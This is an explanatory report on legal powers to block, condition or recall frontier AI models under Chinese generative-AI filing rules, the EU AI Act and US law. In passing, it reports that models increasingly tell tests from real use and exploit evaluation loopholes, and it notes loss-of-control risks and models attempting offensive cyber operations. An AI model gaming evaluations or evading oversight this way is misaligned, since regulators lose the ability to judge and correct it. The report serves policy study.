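# Existing legal powers to block, condition or recall frontier AI models

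## What it means to block, condition or recall a model

Governments have legal powers to stop a company from releasing an advanced AI model, set terms for its release, or take it off the market afterwards. Some of these powers come from laws about AI, chiefly in China and the European Union. Others come from older laws on exports, national emergencies, government purchasing, product safety and personal data, which officials can also apply to AI companies. The effect of any of these powers depends first on who holds a copy of the model when the order arrives.

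Frontier models are the most capable general-purpose AI models of their time. "General-purpose" means that one model can do many kinds of work, such as drafting text, writing computer code and answering scientific questions. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) puts the cost of developing a leading system from scratch at hundreds of millions of US dollars, which keeps the number of developers small. Because the frontier keeps advancing, a legal definition based on a fixed number, such as the amount of computation used in training, will cover more models each year unless lawmakers revise the number.

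A model of this kind is a neural network, a large set of simple processing units joined by connections of different strengths. During training, software runs enormous numbers of examples through the network and adjusts these strengths when the output is wrong. The resulting numbers are called weights, and a frontier model has billions of them. Training takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips, but the weights are only computer files. Anyone with the files and enough computing power can run the model without the developer's help.

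Most people use AI models only through systems that companies build around them, with features such as a chat window, content filters and web access. GPT-5 is a model, while ChatGPT is a system that contains several models. The difference matters in law because some rules apply to the system and others to the model.

### Three ways of using a model

The company that makes a new model is usually the first to use it, and an order that forbids only release does not stop this internal use. Kwon and Casper (2026), in *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation*, define internal deployment as making a system available only within the organisation that developed it. Companies use such systems, for example, to write their software or run experiments for the next model. Charnock, Moreno and colleagues (2026), in *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?*, note that developers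 increasingly use their most capable models internally to automate AI research. These models may have fewer safeguards than customers would get, and some companies run "helpful-only" versions that comply with any request. Outsiders see none of this, so regulators depend largely on what the company tells them.

A hosted model runs on its provider's servers, and customers use it over the internet through an app or an API (a connection for other software). Its weights never leave those servers, as Rozenshtein (2026) points out in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*, so the provider can change or stop the service for everyone at once. In June 2026, Anthropic disabled two models for all customers within hours of an order from the US Commerce Department. A provider can also add a filter, refuse certain requests or close certain accounts, so a government can ask for something short of a shutdown.

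Anyone can download the weights of an open-weight model, such as DeepSeek's R1 or Meta's Llama 4. Users can then retrain the model to remove its safeguards, and the developer cannot make them install a fix. Download sites such as Hugging Face and GitHub can remove the files. According to Bengio and colleagues, removal is a real barrier to casual users but does not affect copies that people have already saved or posted elsewhere. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) treats the spread of risk from released weights as irreversible. A government therefore has to act before publication to keep the weights out of circulation, though a later order can still slow further copying.

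A company can move a model from internal use to hosting and from hosting to open weights, but it cannot undo the release of the weights. Theft could also put the weights beyond its control. As of December 2025 there was no confirmed public case of anyone stealing a model's weights, though Bengio and colleagues doubt that AI data centres could withstand the best-resourced attackers. If weights were stolen, ordering the developer to stop hosting the model would not stop others from running the stolen copy.

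### Block, condition, withdraw, recall

Blocking a release means forbidding it before it happens. Conditioning a release means allowing it only if the company meets stated requirements, such as outside testing, safeguards against a particular misuse, or a limit on who gets access. Withdrawing a model means stopping further supply, and recalling it means taking back what customers already have.

The EU's AI Act defines withdrawal and recall. According to the European Commission's *Article 3* page, withdrawal is any measure that aims to keep an AI system in the supply chain from reaching the market. Recall is any measure that aims to return a system to its provider, take it out of service or disable its use. Both definitions refer to AI systems without mentioning the models inside them. The 2026 amendments to the Act left both unchanged, as artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 3* shows.

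Disabling a model counts as recalling it, so withdrawal and recall are nearly the same for a hosted model. When the provider cuts access, new supply and existing use end together. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) described the June shutdown as "recalling a commercial model", although customers had no copies to return. For open weights, withdrawal means taking down the download page, while a true recall would require every holder of a copy to delete it. The EU wording defines a recall by its aim, so an order could legally count as one and still leave most copies in use.

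A law that blocks a model's release must also define when release happens. The AI Act uses "placing on the market", which means the first time a provider makes a system or general-purpose model available in the EU in the course of a commercial activity. This applies whether or not the provider charges, so giving a model's weights away does not by itself exempt a company.

### Statutes, executive orders, agreements and pressure

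A statute is a law passed by a legislature. When a power comes from a statute, the text specifies who may use it, on what grounds, and what orders they may issue. A company can ask a court to check whether the statute allows an order.

In the United States, an executive order is a written instruction from the president to government departments. It can bind a private company only as far as a statute or the constitution gives the president that authority. For example, President Biden's Executive Order 14110 of October 2023 directed the Commerce Department to make developers of large models report on their training runs, security and test results. Bullock, Van Arsdale and colleagues (2024), in *Existing authorities for oversight of frontier AI models*, traced that duty to the Defense Production Act, a law from the Korean War. The order did not specify which provision it relied on, so they inferred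 it from the wording and from officials' remarks. Executive orders are also easy to undo, and President Trump revoked this one in January 2025.

A voluntary agreement depends on the company's consent. Under a US executive order of June 2026, developers may voluntarily give the government a preview of certain models before any other partner sees them. The threshold for this preview is classified, so outsiders cannot tell which models it covers or why. *Gatekeeping the Frontier*, an analysis from the British defence think tank RUSI, compares this arrangement with the EU's, where the AI Office can demand information and evaluate models under published articles of the AI Act.

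Informal pressure is a request from officials who have other ways to harm the company. According to David Sacks, a former White House AI adviser, the government first asked Anthropic to fix a flaw or pull its model, and issued the June order only after the company refused. Pressure has practical advantages for both sides because it needs no new law, can begin with a phone call, and lets engineers settle details that no statute foresees. But there is often no published test and no formal decision for a court to review. Consent is also hard to distinguish from pressure when the government is a major customer. RUSI argues that "what is offered voluntarily can also be commanded", and that a company has little leverage to refuse if it has just received a supply-chain risk designation, a finding that bars its products from some or all government contracts.

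### Approval beforehand, intervention afterwards

Under approval regulation, a company may not market a product, or in some cases even develop it, until a regulator has examined evidence of its safety and approved it. *Certified Safe* (2024) proposes regulating frontier AI this way, based on how the United States certifies aircraft types. The company bears the burden of proof, so the product stays off the market if the evidence is missing. When an authority intervenes after release, the burden falls on the authority, which must find the danger and justify its order while people are already using the product.

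Some forms fall in between. The US Food and Drug Administration does not approve infant formula, but manufacturers must notify it at least 90 days before they market a new formula, and the agency can object, according to its guide for consumers.

The case for prior approval is strongest for open weights, because they cannot be recalled after release. Prior approval also makes companies hand over evidence that only they have. But an approval is only as reliable as the tests behind it, and Bengio and colleagues report that reliable testing before release has become harder, because models more often distinguish tests from real use and exploit loopholes in evaluations. Regulators who intervene after release can draw on experience with real users, but only after those users have been exposed to any risks.

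Most existing powers over AI outside China and the EU come from general laws. Bullock and colleagues surveyed the American ones in 2024 and concluded that a full licensing regime would almost certainly need new legislation, though export controls, emergency powers, funding conditions and consumer protection law could each achieve part of what licensing would. General laws are already in force, but the conditions for using them may have little to do with how dangerous a model is.

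In 1937, the FDA had legal authority to recover a poisonous drug only because it was mislabelled. *Taste of Raspberries, Taste of Death* (Ballentine, 1981) recounts how a Tennessee company sold a liquid form of the drug sulfanilamide dissolved in diethylene glycol, a poison normally used as antifreeze. The law required no safety tests and did not prohibit selling toxic drugs. More than 100 people died. The FDA assigned nearly all of its 239 field inspectors and chemists to the search and recovered 234 of the 240 gallons. It could seize the stock because the product's name included the word "elixir", which implied that it contained alcohol, and it contained none. If the company had called it a "solution", the FDA would have had no authority to ensure its recovery. In 1938, Congress required proof of safety for new drugs.

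### Five questions to ask of any power

Legal powers differ in what triggers them, who decides, what the authority can order and against whom, how fast the order works, and which court can undo it. In the United States, new medicines need approval before sale but toys do not, and the remedy for a dangerous toy often comes after it has been sold. On 18 June 2026, for instance, the Consumer Product Safety Commission's *GOPO Toys Recalls Pull String Teething Toys* (2026) announced refunds for about 70,410 toys with strings that could lodge in a child's throat. The commission's governing statute has separate provisions for substantial hazards and imminent ones, both published on govinfo.

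| Question | New medicine | Toy already on sale |
|---|---|---|
| What triggers the power? | A company's wish to sell a new drug | A "substantial product hazard", or an imminent and unreasonable risk of death, serious illness or severe injury |
| Who decides? | The FDA | The Commission, after offering a hearing; a federal district court if the risk is imminent |
| What can the authority order, and against whom? | Refusal of approval, which keeps the maker from selling | Public notice, repair, replacement or refund by the maker, distributor or retailer; the court can also order a recall |
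| How fast does it work? | At once, since sales cannot start without approval | After the hearing, or sooner if the court grants temporary relief |
| Which court can undo it? | A federal court of appeals | A federal court reviews the Commission's order; a court of appeals reviews the district court's |

For AI, the third question, who should receive the order, is often the hardest. The developer is the obvious recipient, but an order might instead go to the cloud company that runs the model, the site that offers the download, or the businesses that built products on it. Each controls something different, and some may be in another country, where the order has no force. A government that can reach only a local distributor can stop local supply of a foreign model, but the model stays available in other countries.

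The importance of speed depends on how a model is released. A power that takes six months to exercise is still useful against a hosted model, because the provider can still shut the model off completely at the end of that time. The same power is nearly useless against open weights unless the process starts before they are published. Speed also matters in court challenges. If an order stays in force while the company appeals, and better models appear in the meantime, the company may win after its model has lost most of its commercial value. A developer may therefore care more about whether a judge can suspend the order early on than about the final ruling.

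## China: filing and approval before public launch

In China, companies must put most generative AI services through a government review before offering them to the public. The *Interim Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* impose this requirement. The Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), the national internet regulator, issued them with six other bodies in July 2023, and they took effect that August. The Measures set no threshold for capability or training computation, so a carmaker's voice assistant and a frontier model go through the same procedure.

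The review applies to services with "public opinion properties or the capacity for social mobilization". The Measures do not define this phrase, but it roughly means that the services could shape what people think or help them organise. Between April and June 2024, Bit Wise, a pseudonymous contributor to the newsletter ChinaTalk, interviewed Chinese lawyers with experience of the process. In *SB 1047 with Socialist Characteristics*, Bit Wise found that the phrase generally covers every public-facing product, including chatbots and image generators that people reach through an API. Some industry insiders thought that officials also applied it to products meant only for business customers.

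### From self-assessment to filing number

Article 17 of the Interim Measures requires the provider of such a service to carry out a security assessment and file its algorithm with the regulator. In practice this has become two filings. A company usually starts with an algorithm registration, which dates from 2022 rules on recommendation algorithms and is largely a formality. For public-facing generative AI, the company then makes a second, much harder filing for the large model itself.

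For this second filing, the company assesses its own model and submits the results. According to Bit Wise, the filing also contains the user agreement, the rules for workers who label training data, a list of blocked keywords and a set of test questions. The company then opens test accounts so that the provincial branch of the CAC can test the model before launch. Some lawyers said the CAC hires outside agencies to do this testing. If the answers are unsatisfactory, the company retrains the model and officials test it again.

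The application also goes to the national CAC. Bit Wise's sources disagreed about whether provincial offices test models themselves or only forward the documents, and practice may differ by province. Tech Jacks Solutions' *CAC Filing System* (2026), a compliance vendor's guide, estimates that the whole process takes three to six months. The Measures set no deadline for a decision. When the CAC accepts the filing, it publishes the service's name and filing number, and the provider must display the model's name and number prominently in the product.

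Apps built on a model that has already been filed take a lighter route called registration, which only the local CAC office handles. AppInChina's *What is China's AIGC Filing?*, another vendor's guide, explains that the route depends mainly on who controls the model. An app that calls a filed model through an API usually needs only registration. A company needs the full filing if it downloads an open-weight model and runs it as its own service, or if it changes a model's weights.

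Both lists have grown quickly. Digital Policy Alert's *Published CAC Domestic Generative AI Services Filing List* counts 302 filed services at the end of 2024, 64 from 2023 and 238 from 2024. MLex's *China's generative AI registry expands as filings, registrations surge in 2025* (2026) gives the figures for the end of 2025. The latest figures are in the Cyberspace Administration of China's notice of filings completed in September and October 2026, *关于发布生成式人工智能服务已备案信息的公告（2026年9月至10月）* (2026).

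| Date | Services filed (total) | Apps registered (total) |
|---|---|---|
| End of 2023 | 64 | n/a |
| End of 2024 | 302 | 105 |
| End of 2025 | 748 | 435 |
| 31 October 2026 | 1,245 | 955 |

Few of these services are frontier models. In June 2026 the carmaker Changan completed filing for a model designed for vehicles, and in August the Ministry of Water Resources did so for one about water management.

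### Why a filing works as an approval

Under the 2022 rules on recommendation algorithms, "filing" (bei'an) meant only notifying the authorities, as the word suggests. A company had ten working days after starting its service to submit the form. The 2023 Measures refer back to the same procedure, but for generative AI the regulator moved filing to before launch and began testing the models.

Scholars have disagreed about how much this changed. Zhang (2024), a law professor then at the University of Hong Kong, considered the system lenient and meant to help Chinese companies grow, and cited lawyers who had observed that many firms only had to register their assessments with local offices. Matt Sheehan of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, quoted in Bit Wise, concluded that regulators had made registration more like licensing by withholding acceptance until they were satisfied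 with a model. The lawyers' accounts support Sheehan's view for public-facing products. Zhang's description still fits ordinary algorithm registration and the lighter route for apps.

Companies and state media also treat the filing as permission. Gasgoo's *Changan's Self-Developed Tianshu Large Model Passes National AI Filing Approval* (2026) reports that the carmaker's model had left internal testing and had the clearance it needed for public use. China Daily used the word "approval" in its headline, *China's water sector secures first generative AI model approval* (2026).

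There is little evidence of refusals because the CAC publishes only successful filings. One Chinese AI company told the Financial Times that its model had failed the first round of testing for unclear reasons and passed after some guesswork (Euronews, 2024). A lawyer told Bit Wise that a company cannot really fail, because it can always adjust the model and try again. Some companies may repeat this process for a long time. The news outlet 36kr counted 305 Chinese models in May 2024, of which about 45% had completed filing, but this does not give a refusal rate because the academic institutions that developed 60 of the models may never have applied.

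Some of the delay comes from the regulator's workload. One lawyer said the CAC was struggling with the number of applications and was considering full review only for higher-risk models. In August 2024 the head of the CAC promised to streamline the process and reduce its cost to companies.

Indefinite retesting also makes the decision hard to challenge. The Measures provide no appeal of their own, and a company that has only been asked to make changes has no formal refusal to take to court.

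### The tests and their pass marks

The pass marks are in *Cybersecurity Technology* (2025), a national standard from the State Administration for Market Regulation and the Standardization Administration of China that took effect on 1 November 2025. Its introduction lists filing and registration among the work it supports. The standard covers training data, the model's answers and how the service is run. A company must not collect data from a source if more than 5% of a sample from it is illegal or "unhealthy". The company must also keep a library of at least 10,000 keywords for filtering and update it every week.

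The company builds three banks of questions to test the model's answers. The main bank has at least 2,000 questions covering 31 listed risks. The second has at least 500 questions that the model should refuse, and the third has at least 500 that it should answer. The third bank includes questions about China's political system, history, ethnic groups and culture, so a model cannot pass by refusing every sensitive topic.

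| Test | Minimum sample | Pass mark |
|---|---|---|
| Safe answers, judged by people | 1,000 questions | At least 90% safe |
| Safe answers, judged by software | 1,000 questions | At least 90% safe |
| Questions the model should refuse | 300 questions | At least 95% refused |
| Questions the model should answer | 300 questions | At most 5% refused |

Suppose that human reviewers judge 930 of a chatbot's 1,000 answers safe and the software passes 915. Both scores exceed the required 90%. The chatbot also refuses 9 (3%) of the 300 questions it should answer, which is acceptable. But it refuses 284 (94.7%) of the 300 it should refuse, one fewer than it needs, and missing any required result makes it non-compliant. If the company retrains it to be more cautious, it might refuse 291 (97%) of the questions it should refuse but also 18 (6%) of those it should answer, and it would fail again.

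The 31 risks are mostly kinds of unlawful or offensive content. Eight are violations of "socialist core values", including inciting people to overthrow the socialist system, promoting terrorism, and spreading false and harmful information. Nine concern discrimination, five concern commercial wrongs such as disclosing trade secrets, and seven concern individual rights such as privacy and reputation. The last two, inaccurate and unhelpful answers, matter mainly for services with higher safety needs, such as medical information.

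None of the standard's 31 risks is a dangerous capability or a loss of human control. A recipe for a weapon could count as content that endangers national security or breaks another law. But the standard includes no test for how much a model could help an expert develop a pathogen or break into a computer network, or for whether it would try to evade monitoring. The closest requirements are ordinary security measures, such as auditing software, checking the model for backdoors (hidden triggers that change its behaviour) and watching for malicious inputs.

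The pass marks are also averages across topics, so a model can pass even if it answers every question on one topic badly. If 50 of the 2,000 questions in the main bank concern terrorism, a model that answers all 50 badly would give about 25 bad answers in a random sample of 1,000, and the test allows 100. That tolerance may be reasonable for insults or factual errors, where one bad answer does limited harm, but it would not be reasonable for instructions that could help someone kill thousands of people.

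The standard may also be enforced less strictly than it is written. Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, which published the English translation, questions how enforceable the stricter measures are, given how hard Chinese companies compete and how quickly they release new models.

### Powers after launch

After launch, the regulator can inspect a service and require the provider to explain its training data and algorithms. If the provider breaks the rules, the authorities penalise it under China's cybersecurity, data security and personal information laws. Where those laws are silent, Article 21 of the Interim Measures lets the authorities issue a warning, criticise the provider publicly or order it to correct the problem by a deadline. If the provider refuses to correct the problem, or the circumstances are serious, the authorities must order it to suspend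 the service. Conduct that amounts to a crime can also lead to prosecution.

Providers that find illegal content must stop generating it, remove it, retrain the model and report the matter. Under the national standard, companies should also repeat their internal safety assessment after an important update. According to Bit Wise, companies and the CAC stay in contact after launch, much as they do over other online content.

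Recent enforcement has concentrated on content and labels. *China's CAC Moves to Active AI Enforcement in 2026* (Mills, 2026) reports that the CAC sanctioned the apps Jianying and Jimeng AI in 2026 for breaking the rules on labelling AI-generated material. Authorities also said they had removed 960,000 pieces of illegal or harmful AI-generated content in a three-month campaign, according to a Wall Street Journal article carried by Magzter. Under labelling rules in force since September 2025, app stores must ask developers whether an app generates content with AI and check its labelling materials before listing it.

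Article 20 lets the CAC ask other agencies to use "technical measures" against a foreign service that breaks Chinese rules, which in effect means blocking access from mainland China.

The Cybersecurity Law has included a clause on AI since amendments took effect in January 2026. The clause shows political attention to AI but creates no new legal requirements, according to AI Safety in China, a newsletter from the research organisation Concordia AI. The power to suspend an AI service therefore still comes from the earlier provisions.

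New rules add more specific duties for human-like chatbots, which act as companions or imitate a personality. The final version softened several requirements from the draft but banned virtual partners for minors and required parental consent for children under 14, according to AI Safety in China's *China bans AI partners for minors and lays out AI agent threats*. A legal commentary from the University of Cologne says providers must carry out a security assessment at launch, after a major technical change, and on reaching one million registered users or 100,000 monthly users, among other triggers. A growing service can face a new assessment even if its model hasn't changed. The CAC's latest notice lists 133 new filings for September and October 2026, including one human-like service.

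### Research, internal use and published weights

The Interim Measures do not apply to companies, universities and other bodies that develop or use generative AI without offering it to the public in mainland China. A developer can therefore train a frontier model, run it internally and use it to build the next one without filing. It can also launch abroad first, and Bit Wise suggests that some companies may do so while they wait for a decision in China.

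The Measures do not mention downloadable model weights. They regulate the provision of services, and their definition of a provider includes anyone who offers a service through an API "and other means". On the natural reading, a developer that only publishes weights does not need to file, but a company that uses those weights to run a public chatbot in China does. The regulator could still argue that "other means" covers publishing weights.

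The government could also stop a release in other ways. Webster (2026), in *Will China Crack Down on Open-Weight Models?*, argues that Beijing certainly has the ability to do so, "whether through legal or other means". Officials let companies publish DeepSeek V4, GLM 5.2 and Kimi K3, which Webster takes as a sign that they did not consider the risk unacceptable. According to Reuters reporting cited by CNAS (2026), a US think tank, the Commerce Ministry met Alibaba, ByteDance and Z.ai in July 2026 to discuss curbs on overseas access, up to a bar on public release. Draft export controls followed in October.

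So far, the developer has often decided when to release a model. In August 2026, Z.ai delayed publishing the weights of its GLM-5.3 model because of the cybersecurity risk (*GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*). The company acknowledged that it could not control how people modified the model once the weights were public (Axios, *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking*, 2026).

### Content control and catastrophic risk

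China's system is arguably the strongest pre-release gate in force because officials get access to the model before the public does and can keep the service offline without proving that it is dangerous. The US preview of new models, by comparison, is voluntary.

Critics reply that the government uses this power mainly to control information. Asia Society's *China's Emerging Approach to Regulating General-Purpose Artificial Intelligence* infers that information control is the government's top priority, and notes that providers have lighter pre-launch duties for other risks. Lee (2026), in *Is China Having an AI Safety Debate?*, finds that Chinese developers usually worry more about politically sensitive answers than about future dangerous capabilities. Lee also describes a Chinese community that works on frontier risks but has far less authority than the security and industrial agencies. Zhang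 warned in 2024 that lenient rules could allow accidents, or even disasters, before regulation caught up.

The national standard supports the critics, since a model could pass every test in it and still be highly capable at hacking or biology. A US–UK government analysis quoted by Webster also supports them. It found that the safeguards on Kimi K3, a released model, did not stop the model from attempting offensive cyber operations. The same analysis rated leading Chinese models well behind American ones in that field, and Webster suggests that Chinese officials may be relying on this lag. If American developers encounter a new danger first, Beijing may have time to block the next open release.

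Official interest in these risks is growing. Sheehan and Singer (2025), in *How China Views AI Risks and What to do About Them*, saw increasing concern about loss of control and the abuse of open-source models in a roadmap from China's most influential AI standards body. In September 2026 a new version of the national AI safety framework recognised loss of control and AI-assisted biological threats, and extended to AI agents and open-source models. Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China* reported in August that its risk indices had risen severalfold as several models crossed a key threshold.

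The tests have been slower to change. A state-led safety benchmark announced in July 2026 addresses data leaks and hallucinations (false statements that a model presents as fact), according to Chen's *China works on AI safety benchmark as regulators target large model risks* (2026). In November, AiSeek's *China prepares AI safety rules spanning development to deployment* (2026) described planned standards that would apply from the development stage and address the risk of AI escaping human control, but gave no date.

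China could probably add tests for biology, hacking or loss of control to the filing without a new law, because Article 17 requires a security assessment and doesn't limit what it examines. The CAC would need people able to run such tests and a pass mark stricter than 90%. To cover models that a company keeps in-house, China would have to amend the Measures, because Article 2 exempts such models.

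## European Union: powers to evaluate, restrict and withdraw models

Companies do not need approval to release a general-purpose AI model in the European Union. The AI Act sets duties for the companies that develop these models, known as providers, and lets the European Commission, the EU's executive, intervene after a breach or when a model raises serious risks. Since 2 August 2026 the Commission has been able to demand documents, test models, request that providers restrict or withdraw them, and impose fines. Its AI Office does most of this work.

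National authorities enforce much of the AI Act, but the Commission alone enforces the rules on general-purpose models, according to the European Parliamentary Research Service (2026). *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* (Christoph, 2026) argues that central enforcement avoids a problem with EU data protection law, which 27 national authorities have enforced slowly and unevenly. The rules also apply to foreign companies that offer models in the EU. The Next Web's *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* notes that these companies must appoint a representative there.

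All providers must document their models, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of their training data. Providers of general-purpose AI models with systemic risk, the legal category for the most capable models, must also assess and reduce risks of large-scale harm. Examples in the European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026) include chemical and biological incidents, cyberattacks, harmful manipulation and loss of control. Providers generally have until August 2027 to comply for models that were on the market before 2 August 2025, according to the law firm Wilson Sonsini.

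### Notification without a waiting period

The Act presumes that a model has systemic risk if its training took more than 10^25 operations. According to the European Commission's *Article 52* page, the provider must notify the Commission within two weeks of the model meeting this condition, or of learning that it will. A company planning a large enough training run may therefore have to notify the Commission before training ends.

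The provider can argue that its model poses no systemic risk. If the Commission rejects the argument, the model stays in the category. The Commission can also designate other models, including ones below the threshold, on its own initiative or after a "qualified alert". This is a formal warning from its Scientific Panel of 60 independent experts. After six months, a provider can ask the Commission to reassess such a designation, but it must give new reasons. The Commission must publish a list of the models in the category.

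Unlike a maker of infant formula in the United States, an AI company can give notice under Article 52 and release its model the next day, without waiting for an answer. The Commission learns from these notices which models to watch, but stopping a release requires another power.

### Documents, tests and access to weights

According to the European Commission's *Article 91* page, the Commission can start by requesting the documents that the Act requires providers to keep, and anything else it needs to check compliance. The request must state its legal basis and purpose, the deadline, and the fines for false or incomplete answers. Lawyers may reply for the company, but the company remains responsible for what they send.

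If this information is not enough to judge compliance, the AI Office can evaluate the model itself. It can also evaluate a model with systemic risk to investigate those risks, particularly after a qualified alert. The AI Office must first consult the European AI Board, which represents the member states, according to the European Commission's *Article 92* page. The Commission may then appoint outside experts and request access to the model through an API "or further appropriate technical means and tools, including source code".

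The Act itself does not mention weights here. The details are in the European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026), a set of procedural rules that the Commission adopted on 20 July 2026. The rules entered into force on 10 August, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Evaluations and Proceedings Implementing Act*. Under these rules, access can include:

- the model's weights and source code
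- the computers that host the model
- the ability to inspect and change the system's state while it runs
- every level of access that the provider gives its own employees.

Such access allows tests that a chat window does not. With the weights, for example, an evaluator could retrain the model to remove its safeguards and see what it can do without them. An API test mainly shows how the model behaves with its safeguards in place, so it is less useful for predicting what would happen if someone stole or published the weights.

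Other rules prevent a provider from obstructing the tests. The Commission can specify a minimum speed and capacity, so that a slow connection does not stop evaluators from running enough tests. It can also make the provider switch off logs of what the evaluators do, because the provider could otherwise learn the test questions and train its model to answer them well.

Some companies objected to the breadth of this access. AI & Partners, a Dutch business association, argued that employees' access varies between companies, so it sets an inconsistent standard (PPC Land, *EU draft reveals how Brussels will probe and fine AI model providers*, 2026). It also complained that providers could not contest the terms of access before having to comply. The final regulation requires access to be appropriate to the evaluation's objectives, but it keeps the reference to employees' access and adds no procedure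 for contesting the terms before complying.

### How a request becomes binding

The power to restrict a model is in Article 93, titled "Power to request measures". According to the European Commission's *Article 93* page, the Commission may request "where necessary and appropriate" that a provider comply with its ordinary duties, reduce a systemic risk, or restrict the model's availability on the market, withdraw it or recall it.

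Article 93 lets the Commission "request" measures, but Article 101 allows it to fine a provider that intentionally or negligently fails to comply. The Commission cannot switch a model off itself, so it relies on the provider to comply, if necessary under pressure of a fine. Article 93 covers only providers, so it gives the Commission no power over a cloud company that runs someone else's model or a website that hosts copies of the model's weights.

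The Commission can request risk mitigation only if an evaluation under Article 92 has raised a "serious and substantiated concern" about systemic risk. The clause on restriction, withdrawal and recall does not have this condition, although these measures are usually more drastic. The clause is also not limited to models with systemic risk. On a literal reading, the Commission could request the withdrawal of any general-purpose model without evaluating it, as long as withdrawal was necessary and appropriate.

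In practice, the Commission would probably need strong evidence. EU law requires the Commission's measures to be proportionate, so a provider could argue in court that a software fix or an extra safeguard would have been enough. Christoph describes restriction, withdrawal and recall as the most extreme measures in a graduated system. Still, the lack of a formal threshold could matter when time is short, such as when a company is about to publish the weights of a dangerous model and the Commission might not have weeks to evaluate it.

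Before it requests a measure, the AI Office may hold a "structured dialogue" with the provider. If the provider of a model with systemic risk offers to reduce the risk, the Commission can make that offer binding and declare that there are no further grounds for action. A provider might promise, for example, to give only vetted customers access to a model's hacking abilities until it has better safeguards. Christoph compares this to EU competition law, which lets companies settle an investigation by making commitments, without a formal finding that they broke the law.

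Binding commitments are the closest thing in the Act to a conditional release. They can be faster and more precise than an order because the provider knows its own system best. But the Commission depends on the provider to propose them, and it needs enough technical knowledge to judge whether a promised safeguard would work. If the provider breaks a commitment, the implementing regulation allows the Commission to reopen closed proceedings.

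### What a refusal can cost

The maximum fine is €15 million or 3% of the provider's worldwide turnover in the previous financial year, whichever is higher. The percentage sets the maximum for providers with turnover above €500 million.

| Worldwide annual turnover | 3% of turnover | Maximum fine | Maximum as share of turnover |
|---|---|---|---|
| €100 million | €3 million | €15 million | 15% |
| €500 million | €15 million | €15 million | 3% |
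| €2 billion | €60 million | €60 million | 3% |
| €10 billion | €300 million | €300 million | 3% |

The rule could therefore be hardest on small companies, including AI developers with powerful models and little revenue. But these figures are maximums. The Commission must keep the fine proportionate and consider how serious the infringement was, how long it lasted, and any commitments the provider has made, including those in the EU's voluntary code of practice for general-purpose models.

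Published accounts disagree about the maximum fine for refusing to provide information or access. Christoph gives it as 1% of turnover or €7.5 million. But the European Commission's *Article 101* page, which shows the text in force since July 2026, lists four kinds of conduct under a single ceiling of 3% or €15 million:

- breaking the Act's rules for general-purpose models
- failing to answer a request for information, or answering it incorrectly or misleadingly
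- failing to carry out a measure requested under Article 93
- failing to give the Commission access for an evaluation.

The lower figures match Article 99, which covers misleading answers to national authorities and to the private bodies that certify AI systems. For a provider with a turnover of €10 billion, the maximum fine would be €100 million under those figures and €300 million under Article 101. A company might prefer to withhold documents if the fine for refusing were lower than the fine for the infringement they would reveal, but Article 101 sets the same ceiling for both.

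Even the maximum fine may not be enough to make a large company withdraw a profitable model. Suppose a provider with a worldwide turnover of €10 billion earns €1.5 billion a year from one model in the EU. The maximum fine, €300 million, would equal about ten weeks of that revenue. The Commission could presumably fine the company again if it kept refusing, but the Act does not explain how. Article 101 mentions "periodic penalty payments", which build up until a company complies, only when it describes how to set the amount, and it gives no rate for them. *EU draft lets AI Office restart 5-year fining clock* (Rijo, 2026) reports that in July 2026 the Digital Omnibus, a package of amendments to the Act, gave the Commission an express power to impose such payments over certain AI systems. Those provisions do not cover models as such.

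A fine is also a weak threat against a company with no staff, property or customers in Europe. A developer that only publishes weights from abroad may have nothing in Europe for the authorities to seize.

### Emergency orders before proceedings begin

Article 5(3) of the procedural regulation allows the Commission to order "interim measures" against a provider before opening formal proceedings, a power that does not appear in Articles 91 to 93 or Article 101 of the Act. These measures can include "preventing a general-purpose AI model from being made available on the market". The Commission must show that the case is urgent because of a risk of serious damage to health, safety or another public interest that the Act protects. It must also make a prima facie finding of infringement, meaning that the evidence so far suggests the provider has broken the Act.

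Interim measures are the closest the EU comes to a power to block a release. A full investigation could take months, but an interim measure needs only provisional evidence. But the Commission must identify both a danger and a rule that the provider appears to have broken. For an unreleased model, the breach might be a failure to notify the Commission about the model or to assess its risks. Lawyers disagree about how far the Act applies to models still in testing.

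It is unclear whether the Commission could give itself the power to order interim measures. It based the regulation on two paragraphs of the AI Act. One allows it to adopt detailed arrangements for evaluations, and the other allows "detailed arrangements and procedural safeguards" for proceedings that may end in a fine. Neither mentions interim measures. The regulation begins with six numbered explanations of its purpose, none of which explains these measures.

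EU law limits what the Commission can do in this kind of regulation, called an implementing act. In *Parliament v Commission* (2014), the Court of Justice said that the Commission may use an implementing act to add detail to a law but not to amend or supplement it. The Court upheld the act in that case, which concerned the EU's job-search network, because it only added detail. An order that keeps a product off the market before any formal finding looks more like a new power than a detail. When the EU's legislators wanted the Commission to be able to order interim measures against large online platforms, they wrote that power into the Digital Services Act itself.

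The Commission's most convincing counterargument is that Article 93 already allows it to restrict a model where necessary and appropriate, without requiring a full evaluation. On this view, Article 5(3) only sets out how to use that existing power in an emergency. The Commission could also cite *Camera Care*, a 1980 competition case. The law at the time did not mention interim measures, but the Court held that the Commission could order them because its power to end infringements might otherwise be ineffective.

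A third argument comes from Article 94 of the AI Act, reproduced in Mishcon de Reya's *Article 94*. The provision gives model providers the procedural rights in Article 18 of the EU's 2019 market surveillance regulation. Those rights include a hearing before an authority acts, unless health, safety or another public interest makes the matter too urgent. This exception is worded much like Article 5(3), which suggests that legislators expected some urgent measures against models. But Article 18 governs how an authority treats a company, not which measures it can order.

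The source of the power also affects what happens if a provider disobeys. Article 101 allows fines for ignoring a measure under Article 93, but it does not mention interim measures under the implementing regulation. A provider could therefore argue that it cannot be fined for ignoring one. The Commission could reduce this risk by issuing an urgent restriction under Article 93 as well.

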